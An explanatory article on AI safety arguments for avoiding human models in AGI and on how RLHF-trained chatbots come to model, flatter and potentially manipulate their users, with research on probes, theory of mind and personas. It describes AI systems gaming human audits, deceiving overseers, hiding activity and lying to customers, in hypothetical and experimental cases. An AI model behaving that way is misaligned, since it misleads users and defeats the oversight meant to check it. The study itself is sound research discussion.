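# Avoiding Human Models in AI, and the Assistants Trained to Predict and Please People

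## Task-directed AGI, human models and conversational assistants

In AI safety research, a human model is any part of an AI system that represents what people believe, want, approve of or will do. Between 2015 and 2021 a few researchers, most of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed building very capable AI with as few such models as possible. They worried that a system that understands people well is close to one that manipulates them. Companies take the opposite approach with the AI that later came into mass use, training it on human writing and then tuning it on human approval.

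### Limited tasks and limited knowledge

The proposal grew out of the question of which kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safest to build first. AGI means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had distinguished a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals, from a "genie", which carries out orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed the idea of a genie on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines such a system as one that follows a series of orders from people, each limited in scope. The system can complete each order with a bounded amount of effort and resources, unlike an open-ended goal, which more effort can always fulfil a little further.

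*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of asking a machine to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Most of the difficulty lies in getting it to *just* paint the cars. It should not paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car, or build self-replicating paint machines that keep going after the last car is done. It should have an abort button that also stops any machines it has built. A sovereign would not be given orders like this, but would work out for itself what was good in the long run and do it.

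Arbital gives several reasons why the task-directed system might be easier to make safe. It can stop and ask its user when an order is ambiguous, and its tasks come to an end. Explaining to a machine how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. Arbital claims only a modest gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that whoever gives the orders faces a temptation to misuse the system for as long as it runs.

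A limited task also seemed to permit limits on what the system knows. Almost any knowledge might help with an open-ended goal, so a sovereign would presumably improve itself in every direction. A system that paints cars needs some chemistry, some robotics, a way of recognising cars and at least enough knowledge of people to avoid injuring them. It doesn't obviously need to know what car owners fear or how to persuade them. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, summed up the approach as "don't run the search". If a system never looks for ways to influence its users, it needs no further safeguard to reject the ones it would have found. He also saw that this might fail, because a general intelligence has no separate modules for cars and planes that engineers could set to different strengths, and ability in one domain may come with general ability. Knowledge about minds could come with it too.

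Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a task-directed AGI that is kept from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows, though it may model material objects and technology extremely well. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside the head. In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a related design he called STEM AI, in which a system is trained only on science, engineering and mathematics problems and kept from modelling anything else.

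### What counts as a human model

Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind and research associate at MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at MIRI, popularised the term "human model". In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they observed that human values are very hard to write down, so much safety research tried to have the system learn them from what people say they want, what they do or what they approve of. They used "human model" for whatever such a system learns, and also for models and imitations of other aspects of human thought and behaviour, whether or not they were built to capture preferences.

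This definition is broad, and systems can meet it to very different degrees. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word contains a minimal human model. A program that predicts which of two answers a customer will rate higher contains a more specific one. Kumar and Garrabrant granted that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it, so a system with no human model may be impossible. Designers can still choose how much a system learns about people and how directly.

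Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from the procedures that stand in for them. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection, which they may not fully know themselves. The stand-ins include approval and what looks good to someone with limited information and time to think. Success means satisfying actual preferences, but human models represent the stand-ins. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a highly accurate machine-learning model of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a model could predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about what people want when they approve of something they would reject if they understood it better.

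Yudkowsky's 2016 list contains a simple example of the same problem. One person holds strawberries and other objects up to a camera, and a second person presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The concepts "strawberries" and "events that make the second person press the button" fit the training examples equally well. A machine that learned the second concept might study the person instead of the fruit, looking for other ways to get the button pressed.

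An independent audit is a check on a system's output that nobody has fitted the system to pass. Human judgment is the usual check on AI systems, and Kumar and Garrabrant's leading concern was that it stops being independent once a system has learned to model it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

### From Arbital to ChatGPT

The Arbital article on task-directed AGI existed by 31 December 2015, when Yudkowsky (2015) was answering objections in the discussion beneath it. The list of open problems followed in March 2016, with the remark that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed AGI. By December 2017, such systems were part of the good outcome that MIRI (2017) considered most likely. A careful project would use early AGI to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks,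 enough to end the period of acute danger, and would give the system the bare minimum of capabilities for that job. Humanity could then take its time over fully autonomous systems. The strategy was to limit capabilities in general, and it did not single out knowledge of people.

The idea drew disagreement from the start, most persistently from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher. Commenting on Yudkowsky's list, he described a system that would treat "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn from the rejections. On Arbital, he doubted that a machine could carry out instructions at all without good predictions about the person giving them. Yudkowsky replied that the machines anyone ought to build first would probably not predict people reliably when it mattered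 most, which was a reason to keep asking real people. Christiano also wrote there that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness as the behaviorist genie's for the sake of safety. He was also first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, one of the works OpenAI later cited for the method it used to train its assistants.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in February 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that most of the practical proposals in the field had human modelling built into their basic setup. These included debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and value learning, in which a system infers what people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant called work without human models neglected and asked for more of it alongside the existing research, but wrote that their arguments were "not intended to be decisive".

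Garrabrant discussed avoiding human models with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, in February 2021, and the transcript appeared that August. Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but he would not have put resources into avoiding human models. Garrabrant presented the approach as worth investigating but was not very confident that it would work. It thus remained a minority interest, even among people who took the danger seriously.

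OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the second half of 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

### How companies make an assistant

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained on human text and then tuned to converse with users and help them. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before, using a very large collection written mostly by people. The resulting system can continue text but does not yet reliably do what users ask. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing a list of exam problems.

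*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's remedy, a three-step process applied to GPT-3, its large language model of the time. In the first step, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good responses, and the model learns to produce similar ones. In the second, people compare several of the model's outputs for the same request, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which one a person would prefer. The third step is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

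Preference training is later training that rewards the responses that people, or models of people's judgments, rate higher. The version that starts from human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI found that people preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This was a striking improvement for a fairly small amount of extra training, but it was measured by human preference, which the training had aimed to satisfy.

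OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same method, using conversational data. According to its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers wrote the demonstrations as dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. For the comparisons, OpenAI picked some of the chatbot's messages at random from its conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them. The company repeated the process several times.

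OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that during reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth", so nothing in that stage directly checked whether an answer was correct. The model's answers were also too long, which OpenAI attributed partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Wordiness is a mild fault, but it has the same structure as the problem that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. The training captured what looked good to the raters, and users got something slightly different from what they wanted. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2022, as OpenAI notes, so the original training method illustrates the principle but is not a guide to the details of any current product.

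### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

Critics of assistants often use the words "sycophancy", "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely, and the evidence for each differs in kind. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or good advice support. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgment.

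Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should put his savings into a restaurant, and the plan is poor. If the assistant calls the plan exciting because he is plainly excited, that is sycophancy, and he may leave believing what he believed before, only more firmly. If it takes him through the rent, the wages and the number of meals he would need to sell, and he drops the idea, it has persuaded him fairly. If it works on his fear of looking timid until he signs the lease that evening, it has manipulated him, which it could do without saying anything false.

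The categories overlap. Flattery can be used to manipulate, and much manipulation is also persuasion. But a system can be very sycophantic and hardly change anyone's mind, or very persuasive while telling people things they do not want to hear. The definitions also do not require the machine to intend anything. Training that rewards agreeable answers can produce them whether or not the system has anything like a goal of pleasing people.

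Today's assistants acquire human models, as Kumar and Garrabrant define them, at both main stages of training. The first stage, pretraining, uses text made by people. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained on human-made text and video would be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world. The second stage, RLHF, uses a reward model that closely matches their example of a human model, a program that predicts human approval. They were reasoning from first principles about a future AGI designing a city's transit system. The assistants that now fit their definition answer everyday questions for a large part of the world's population, and researchers can measure whether modelling people and training on their approval leads to flattery, to influence over what users believe, and to tests that no longer catch the faults they were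 designed to find.

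## Why modelling people was expected to lead to manipulation

### The independent audit

*Thoughts on Human Models* describes a hypothetical case in which the planners of a new city want an AGI to design its mass transit system. They think they have probably made the AGI safe but aren't certain, so they test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. They give it data about a made-up city, then about stranger ones to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking design and supports it with arguments, figures and other evidence. The planners must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it recommends.

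Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the AGI had no human model. If it knows a great deal about trains, tunnels and passenger numbers but very little about planners, it can hardly impress them except by designing something good. An AGI that can also predict what planners approve of could tailor its design to win their approval. The design would probably still be good in many respects, but wherever a good design and an impressive one differ, the planners have to worry that they are getting the impressive one. For instance, it might include an optimistic forecast of passenger numbers and defer maintenance costs until just after the period reviewers usually examine.

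The error tends to favour designs that look good because the planners are also the judges. If they could directly measure whether the finished system would serve the city, they could reject designs that merely look good. But they have only their own judgment, which the AGI has learned to predict.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y, it is H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. It is zero when X and Y are independent. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when a system has a human model, its outputs share more information with the human judgment used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to an exam. A student's score reflects knowledge of the subject fairly well if the student studied the subject. If the student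 studied past papers instead, the score reflects skill at passing the exam, and the higher it is, the less it reveals about anything else. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it.

Invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of the designs a system produces are good, and good designs pass human review 90% of the time. Bad designs pass 10% of the time if the system has no information about the reviewers, but 80% of the time if it has learned what they like.

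| Out of 1,000 designs | System without a model of the reviewers | System with a model of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 270 | 270 |
| Bad designs that pass | 70 | 560 |
| All designs that pass | 340 | 830 |
| Chance that a passed design is good | 0.27/0.34, about 79% | 0.27/0.83, about 33% |

The system makes no more good designs than before, though anyone watching the pass rate would think it had improved enormously. A pass is now hardly any evidence that a design is good. Planners who knew beforehand that 30% of designs were good would put the chance at 33% after a successful review.

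The drop is this steep because bad designs in the example are common and easy to make look good. If 95% of the designs were good to begin with, learning to please the reviewers would only lower the chance that a passed design was good from about 99% to about 96%. Similarly, Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system with a human model to fool people to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

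Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models would not make the audit perfectly independent. If the planners spot a flaw in the sandbox, they will probably reject the design, debug the system and try again. The debugging is a problem because a change that hides a flaw gets the next design through review just as well as a change that fixes it. Rejecting designs and asking for new ones without changing the system would do no harm. In the example, the first design to pass would still be good 79% of the time.

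Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, because the selection happens outside the system, in the cycle of auditing and repair. In-loop optimisation happens when the system's own training or search favours outputs that people will approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much stronger, partly because it operates far more often. A team might go through a dozen rounds of debugging, whereas a system could test thousands of candidate designs against its model of the planners before showing them any.

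People also dislike being fooled, so an accurate enough model of their preferences would include that dislike. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised the point but were reluctant to depend on it, because the system would have to learn this preference correctly and act on it. An audit by the planners would be a poor way to check whether it had.

### From predicting people to manipulating them

The audit argument applies even if the engineers build exactly what they intended. Kumar and Garrabrant also considered engineering mistakes. The first AGI may differ slightly from the intended design because of bugs or confusion, so they wanted every design close to the intended one to be safe too.

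They argued that human models make this harder, writing that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." With a good psychological model, a system could predict which mistakes its overseers are likely to make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. This would make it much easier for the system to hide its activity, break into supposedly secure computers or manipulate people outright.

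A clinic might have software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and decide to use it to choose reminders. The software now predicts how likely a patient is to turn up after each of several messages, and sends the most effective one. This is a useful service if the choice is between "Your appointment is on Tuesday" and "Please ring us if you can't come". But if a language model writes the candidates, one will eventually be something like "The doctor is worried about your results". The software may well send it, whether or not it is true. The part of the software that models patients is unchanged. The clinic has only added a search through possible messages, which takes very little code. Yudkowsky wanted a limited AI never to run this kind of search.

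The claim can sound too strong, because whether a human model is close to manipulation depends on how detailed it is and on whether anything uses it to choose actions that affect people. One reader of the 2019 essay gave the example of a data scientist who wants to predict which crimes a police department will solve, so that detectives can concentrate on those. The reader asked whether anyone would object that such a program was too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime. It clearly isn't, because it is a simple statistical formula that doesn't choose any actions. The clinic's first program was harmless for the same reason.

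Kumar and Garrabrant had some more speculative worries about very capable systems. If a bug turned a limited task into an open-ended goal, they would prefer that goal to be about abstract puzzles rather than human preferences. A system built around human preferences would pursue the opposite of what people want if the sign of its goal were reversed. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug reversed the reward but left the model's text fluent. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

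If a system cares about human values, other actors can also try to influence it by threatening what people value. Shah replied that such threats only hurt people if the system shares their values, and that he would much rather have a system that does. Finally, a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, in which case mistreating it would be what Bostrom calls "mind crime".

### Garrabrant's revised reason

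By early 2021 Garrabrant thought the essay had left out his best reason. He explained that Kumar had written the essay after Garrabrant ranted at him. Garrabrant believed that a system that models people is liable to slide into manipulating them, but he was more worried that someone inspecting the system would be unable to tell which of the two it was doing.

In his conversation with Shah, he imagined twenty years of serious work on understanding what goes on inside AI systems. He thought this might be enough to distinguish a system having superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers for legitimate purposes from one that is trying to manipulate them. Both would represent what the overseer knows and expects, and use this to decide what to say.

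Garrabrant therefore wanted a rule that was easier to enforce. A school could try to stop pupils cheating with their phones by monitoring their screens, but it is much simpler to ban phones from the exam room, even though this also rules out many harmless uses. He proposed a similar ban on AI thinking about people. The rule could exclude some good behaviour, so long as it excluded the bad and left enough of the good to get humanity through the period of greatest danger. He suggested that an AI could think about better transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers without ever thinking about people. Whether this would be enough to make the world safe is a separate dispute.

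Eli Tyre, who moderated the conversation, suggested that manipulation might be easier to notice under such a rule, because there is no sharp line between good communication and dishonest persuasion when the subject involves people. Success in other subjects comes from mastering the material. Tricking the judge is a quite different activity, so it should stand out.

Someone would still have to enforce the rule. Arbital's article on the behaviorist genie lists possible requirements, including a reliable way to detect when the system tries to model a human or something humans have partly influenced. People could approve each new topic, but this would take a great deal of vigilance, especially if the system tried to model a new aspect of human behaviour every second. Garrabrant had no finished method either. He imagined checking whether a system's internal workings share information with facts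 about people, but he did not think ordinary mutual information was the right measure, and the right one might be a concept nobody has invented yet.

This version of the argument depends more on what people can find out about AI systems than on how those systems tend to behave. If researchers learned to recognise manipulation by examining a system's internals, much of Garrabrant's case would no longer hold, even for systems that understood people extremely well. Shah was far more optimistic than Garrabrant that researchers would learn to do this, but he agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its job is close to manipulation.

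### Replies from Shah and Christiano

Shah also disagreed about where human models come from. Much of the research that Garrabrant criticised relies on human feedback during training. One example is iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to have people solve hard problems with AI helpers and then train a new system to do what the people and helpers can do together. Shah argued that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task and much less on the source of the feedback. He suggested rating that amount from 0 to 10 instead of asking whether a system models people at all. A physics system built with iterated amplification could end up modelling people very little, while a system for sales or marketing would have to model customers whatever form the feedback took.

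Garrabrant replied that people in these schemes do more than mark answers. They also oversee how the system reaches them, which draws on much more of what is specific to human judgment. Shah agreed. He said feedback on results can be nearly free of information about people, since a transistor either switches at the required speed or doesn't. But feedback on the process will contain a lot of information about the people who give it, which the system will pick up, unless there is a correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on who is judging. Shah guessed that process feedback might give a physics system ten times as much human information, though he admitted he made up the number. For sales or marketing he put the increase at about 1%, because the task already requires so much information about people.

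He said later in the conversation that he had started out with a stronger claim. But his concession does not prove Garrabrant right, because process feedback is also a safety measure. A system credited only for results may reach them by methods that its makers do not understand and would not approve of. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger of his own approach, and he was unsure which danger was greater.

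The disagreement makes little difference for conversational assistants. Their task is to talk to people, explain things and give advice, which puts them near the sales end of Shah's scale whatever training method a company uses. His reply is reassuring about an AI that designs transistors, but it gives no reason to expect an assistant to know little about its users.

Shah answered the audit argument separately in written comments. He agreed that making audits less independent would increase the risk, but he thought this mattered far less than choosing a training scheme likely to produce a safe system. He also pointed out that a system can't do what people want without some information about what they want, so the audit could never be wholly independent.

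In the transit example, suppose a system with a human model produces more good designs because it understands passengers better, but its bad designs still pass review 80% of the time. The share of good designs in its output would have to rise from 30% to about 77% before a design that passed was as trustworthy as one from the system without a human model. That is a big improvement but not an absurd one, given that transit systems are for people. However, the planners would have trouble confirming it, because they usually check designs through the same review that has lost its value.

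Christiano had made a more fundamental objection several years earlier. In a comment under his name on Arbital's article about the behaviorist genie, he found it hard to imagine engineers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. He wrote that such a failure would be "a super scary bug that indicates something deeply wrong" and would probably cause trouble one way or another. He assumed that MIRI would agree.

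Christiano is surely right that keeping a safe's combination from an employee who would empty it does not make the employee honest. But someone who has just hired a stranger can reasonably keep the combination secret for a while and use that time to check whether the stranger is honest. The builders of a first AGI would be in a similar position. They would not know whether it had a deep fault, and if it did, they would be better off if it knew less about them.

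Christiano's objection is also weaker against the audit argument, which does not depend on the kind of fault he described. A system that pleases reviewers because its training rewarded it for doing so is working as built. Christiano could fairly reply that such a reward is itself the deep fault, in which case the disagreement is mostly about what to repair.

### Whose aim a manipulation serves

Discussions of manipulative AI often concern a machine with its own goals, but an assistant could also manipulate people to improve a metric its developer chose or to follow someone else's instructions. For example, it might falsely tell a man who wants to cancel a subscription that he will lose ten years of family photographs if he does.

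The assistant may be deceiving the customer to achieve a goal it acquired during training that nobody intended, such as staying in use. Or the developer may have rewarded conversations after which customers stayed, so that training favoured whatever kept them, including lies. This could happen even if nobody at the company wanted the assistant to lie and the assistant had no goal beyond the conversation. Or the company selling the subscription may have told the assistant to stop people leaving by any means it could.

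The man reads the same false sentence in every case, but how to prevent it depends on the cause. If the assistant has unintended goals, prevention requires research into what goals training produces and how to detect them. If the developer's measure rewards lies, the developer can change it once it notices. If the assistant is following the seller's orders, making it more obedient would make the problem worse, and the developer or a regulator would have to limit what sellers can order.

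Researchers may learn little about other sources of manipulation from evidence about one. For example, if they tell an assistant to persuade people and it succeeds, they learn that it can persuade people, but not whether it would do so without being told.

Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments cover these possibilities unevenly. Their worry about audits applies most directly to a developer that judges its system by human approval. Their worry about bugs is largely about a system that deceives its overseers in pursuit of goals the overseers did not choose. They discuss outside actors who might threaten or manipulate an AI, but say little about people who might use one to manipulate others. Someone willing to misuse a capable assistant could do this even if the assistant had no bugs or unexpected goals.

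### Five predictions

Kumar, Garrabrant and Shah were discussing systems much more capable than the language models of the time, and some of their arguments may be impossible to test on assistants. But the case against human models also implies five predictions that researchers can test on the systems people now use, and some of these could be true even if others are false.

1. Training on approval rewards looking good over being good. People's ratings of an assistant should then rise by more than the accuracy of its answers or the quality of its advice would justify, and some faults should get worse because raters like them.

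2. A better model of the person makes this worse. An assistant that knows a user's politics or hopes should tilt its answers towards them more than it would for a stranger. If it mostly used this knowledge to explain things more clearly, that would count against the prediction.

3. Skill at modelling people brings skill at manipulating them. Systems that predict people better should also be better at changing what they believe or do, including by unfair means. Success at persuading people with good evidence would not be enough to confirm this, because it may come from knowing the subject well.

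4. Audits lose value. As systems learn more about their reviewers, a larger share of bad outputs should pass review, as in the transit example. Good behaviour during a test should also become a poorer guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

5. Inspection cannot separate modelling from manipulation. Researchers could train one system to help people and another to manipulate them, then ask inspectors to tell which is which from their internal workings. Reliable success would count against Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models, though he had far more capable systems in mind.

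## How language models come to model the people they talk to

Pretraining gives a language model one task, which is to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum

−Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared, xₜ, given the tokens before it. The penalty for a token is small if the model expected it and large if it didn't. Nothing in this formula mentions people. But people wrote most of the text, and what someone writes next depends on what they know, how they feel and what they want.

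Take an email that breaks off in the middle of a sentence:

> Fourth email about the boiler. Your man said it was the "diverter valve", whatever that is, and that he'd be back on Tuesday. It is now Friday and I am bathing a six-month-old with water from the kettle. If nobody comes by Monday I will

The writer is probably a tenant and the reader a landlord, though neither word appears. The writer remembers what the repairman promised but knows little about boilers, so a technical suggestion about water pressure is unlikely to follow. The count of emails suggests anger, so "be ever so grateful" is also unlikely. The writer wants the landlord to act, so the sentence will probably end with something a landlord would mind, such as losing rent or hearing from the council. To predict the ending well, a predictor needs some idea of the writer, including what the writer thinks the landlord fears.

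If the next word is "withhold", a predictor that has inferred only that a verb comes next might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a penalty of about 10 bits. One that has inferred that the writer is an angry tenant might give it 1 in 20, for a penalty of about 4.3 bits. Training favours whatever internal calculations reduce this penalty, whether or not anyone wanted the model to learn about tenants.

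A system trained to predict how balls roll down slopes in a virtual world would gain nothing by modeling an author. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that promoting this kind of research might make advanced AI less likely to acquire human models by default.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from a base model, one that has had only pretraining. The model was completing a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. It had David write her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that this requires a model of what both characters believe and want. A sceptic could answer that stories about rivals often contain betrayals, and that a model could learn this pattern from the words alone. Good predictions aren't enough to show which explanation is right,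 so researchers have also looked inside the models.

### Reading a user's traits from inside a model

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. A linear probe is a simple program that uses this list to estimate something, such as whether the user is over 64. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

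In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an early open chatbot from Meta. They had language models invent about 13,900 conversations, specifying each user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status so that the right answer was known. The best probes picked the right category for 94% to 98% of the invented conversations held back from training.

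The researchers also altered the numbers to see whether the chatbot's answers would change. Its original answer to a question about travelling to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed its internal state towards "low socioeconomic status", its answer was that there were no direct flights. For each trait, they steered the answers to 30 questions in opposite directions, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended kinds of user at least 93% of the time.

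The probes' high scores are weaker evidence of an internal model of the user than they look. In a talk, Viegas (2024), a co-author of the dashboard paper, gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe that labels this user wealthy may have found a representation of a rich person, or only a trace of the word "Rolls-Royce". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using any data from inside the chatbot. The classifier scored 92% to 98%, about as well as the probes. Because the invented users' messages revealed their traits, Garg concluded that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

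Garg's result does not undermine the steering experiments, since a text classifier cannot explain why changing the chatbot's internal state changes its advice. But steering has a different weakness, because pushing the chatbot towards cheap travel might make it talk about cheap travel even if it had never connected the topic with the person asking.

Later studies have used better tests. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported similar internal directions in several open-weight chatbots, whose parameters anyone can download. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared what could be read inside a model with the assumptions behind its answers. For example, a model may give the dollar exchange rate in euros to someone who has mentioned the Eiffel Tower. Choi and colleagues trained a second language model to answer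 questions about the first one's internal state. In real conversations, the second model's answers matched the gender implied by the first model's later answers 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time, as one would want from a tool meant to detect a model's assumptions about a user.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the model's own guesses about the user. The researchers gave three open models about 27,000 real conversations and some 31,000 prompts written to provoke misbehaviour, and had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user's gender, income, mood and ten other traits. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's internal state at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. A copy of the model that had not seen the conversation received only these numbers and the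 questions, so its only information about the user came from them. Training pushed the copy's answers towards the original's.

Holmov and colleagues could change a model's guess about a user by editing the numbers, and this could also change which film the model recommended or who the hero of a story was. In Llama 3.1, the edits changed the intended guess 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The targeted edits also changed guesses about other traits 37% of the time, so the model does not store traits separately.

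The study also suggests that earlier experiments had been too easy. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts in which an opening remark made the user's traits obvious. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. Together, the experiments are good evidence that chatbots represent something about their users and that this affects their answers. However, the models tested were fairly small, and a multiple-choice question about the user may prompt a guess that the model would not otherwise have made.

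### Tests of theory of mind

Someone who wants to explain a thing well, or to deceive, needs to know what the other person believes as well as cruder facts such as their age and income. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend theory of mind, and they often test it with stories about false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". To pass, the reader must realise that the character expects chocolate, although the reader knows the bag contains popcorn.

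The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. In one such task, a character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character believed the bag contained chocolate, apparently because it had learned how the usual story goes.

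Some of the ability seems to come from text prediction alone. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. For example, a character puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket, with or without the first character seeing. The passage ends with something like "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket".

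Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. One of the top scorers was a base model, with no training as an assistant. Models did about eight percentage points better for every tenfold increase in parameters. Training to follow instructions made no clear difference.

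These models are small by commercial standards. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models now often pass short false-belief tests but do worse than people on tests with longer stories and more characters. Much of this gap comes from losing track of the plot. When researchers made sure that GPT-4o had tracked events correctly, it came close to human performance on two of the tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering also cope better with altered stories.

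Progress on a harder test called FANToM has been fast. It uses conversations that people join and leave, and asks in several ways who knows what. To pass a scenario, a model must answer every version of the question correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3%. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* (2026) reran part of the test and found that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, against 87.5% for people. Models sometimes assumed that latecomers knew what the group had said before they arrived. But some answers were marked wrong because of faults in the test. In one conversation, a man greets Nina as Elena, who had heard his story earlier. The model answered that he thinks Nina knows the story, which is reasonable, but the official answer is that he thinks she doesn't.

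Researchers also disagree about what a good score would prove. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that most tests measure whether a model can predict other people's behaviour but not whether it adapts to a new partner. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found that models can often state what a character believes without using that belief to predict what the character will do. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, concluded that GPT-4o lacks a consistent account of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

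A system that predicts people by shortcuts still has a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, so most of this dispute does not affect whether assistants have one. It does affect how dangerous the model could be, because shortcuts fail in unfamiliar situations, and a system that can identify what someone believes but not predict what they will do about it would be poor at manipulating people. Judging by the FANToM scores, such weaknesses may not last long.

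### The character who answers

A base model can continue text in almost anyone's voice, but an assistant has to answer as a single character. The underlying model processes a chat as a document in which a user and an "Assistant" take turns, and it writes the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues argue that an assistant's later training mainly determines what kind of character the Assistant is. The model builds this character from what it learned about people, fictional characters and machines during pretraining.

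When researchers trained models to hide security holes in code, the models also started expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if training teaches the model what sort of character would behave this way. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes them on request is just following instructions.

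Researchers can also find internal patterns that are active when a model reads text by sycophantic or secretive people. Adding these patterns to the model's activity makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive too. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control an assistant's character traits. An assistant therefore seems to use what it has learned about people both to interpret the user and to produce its own behaviour.

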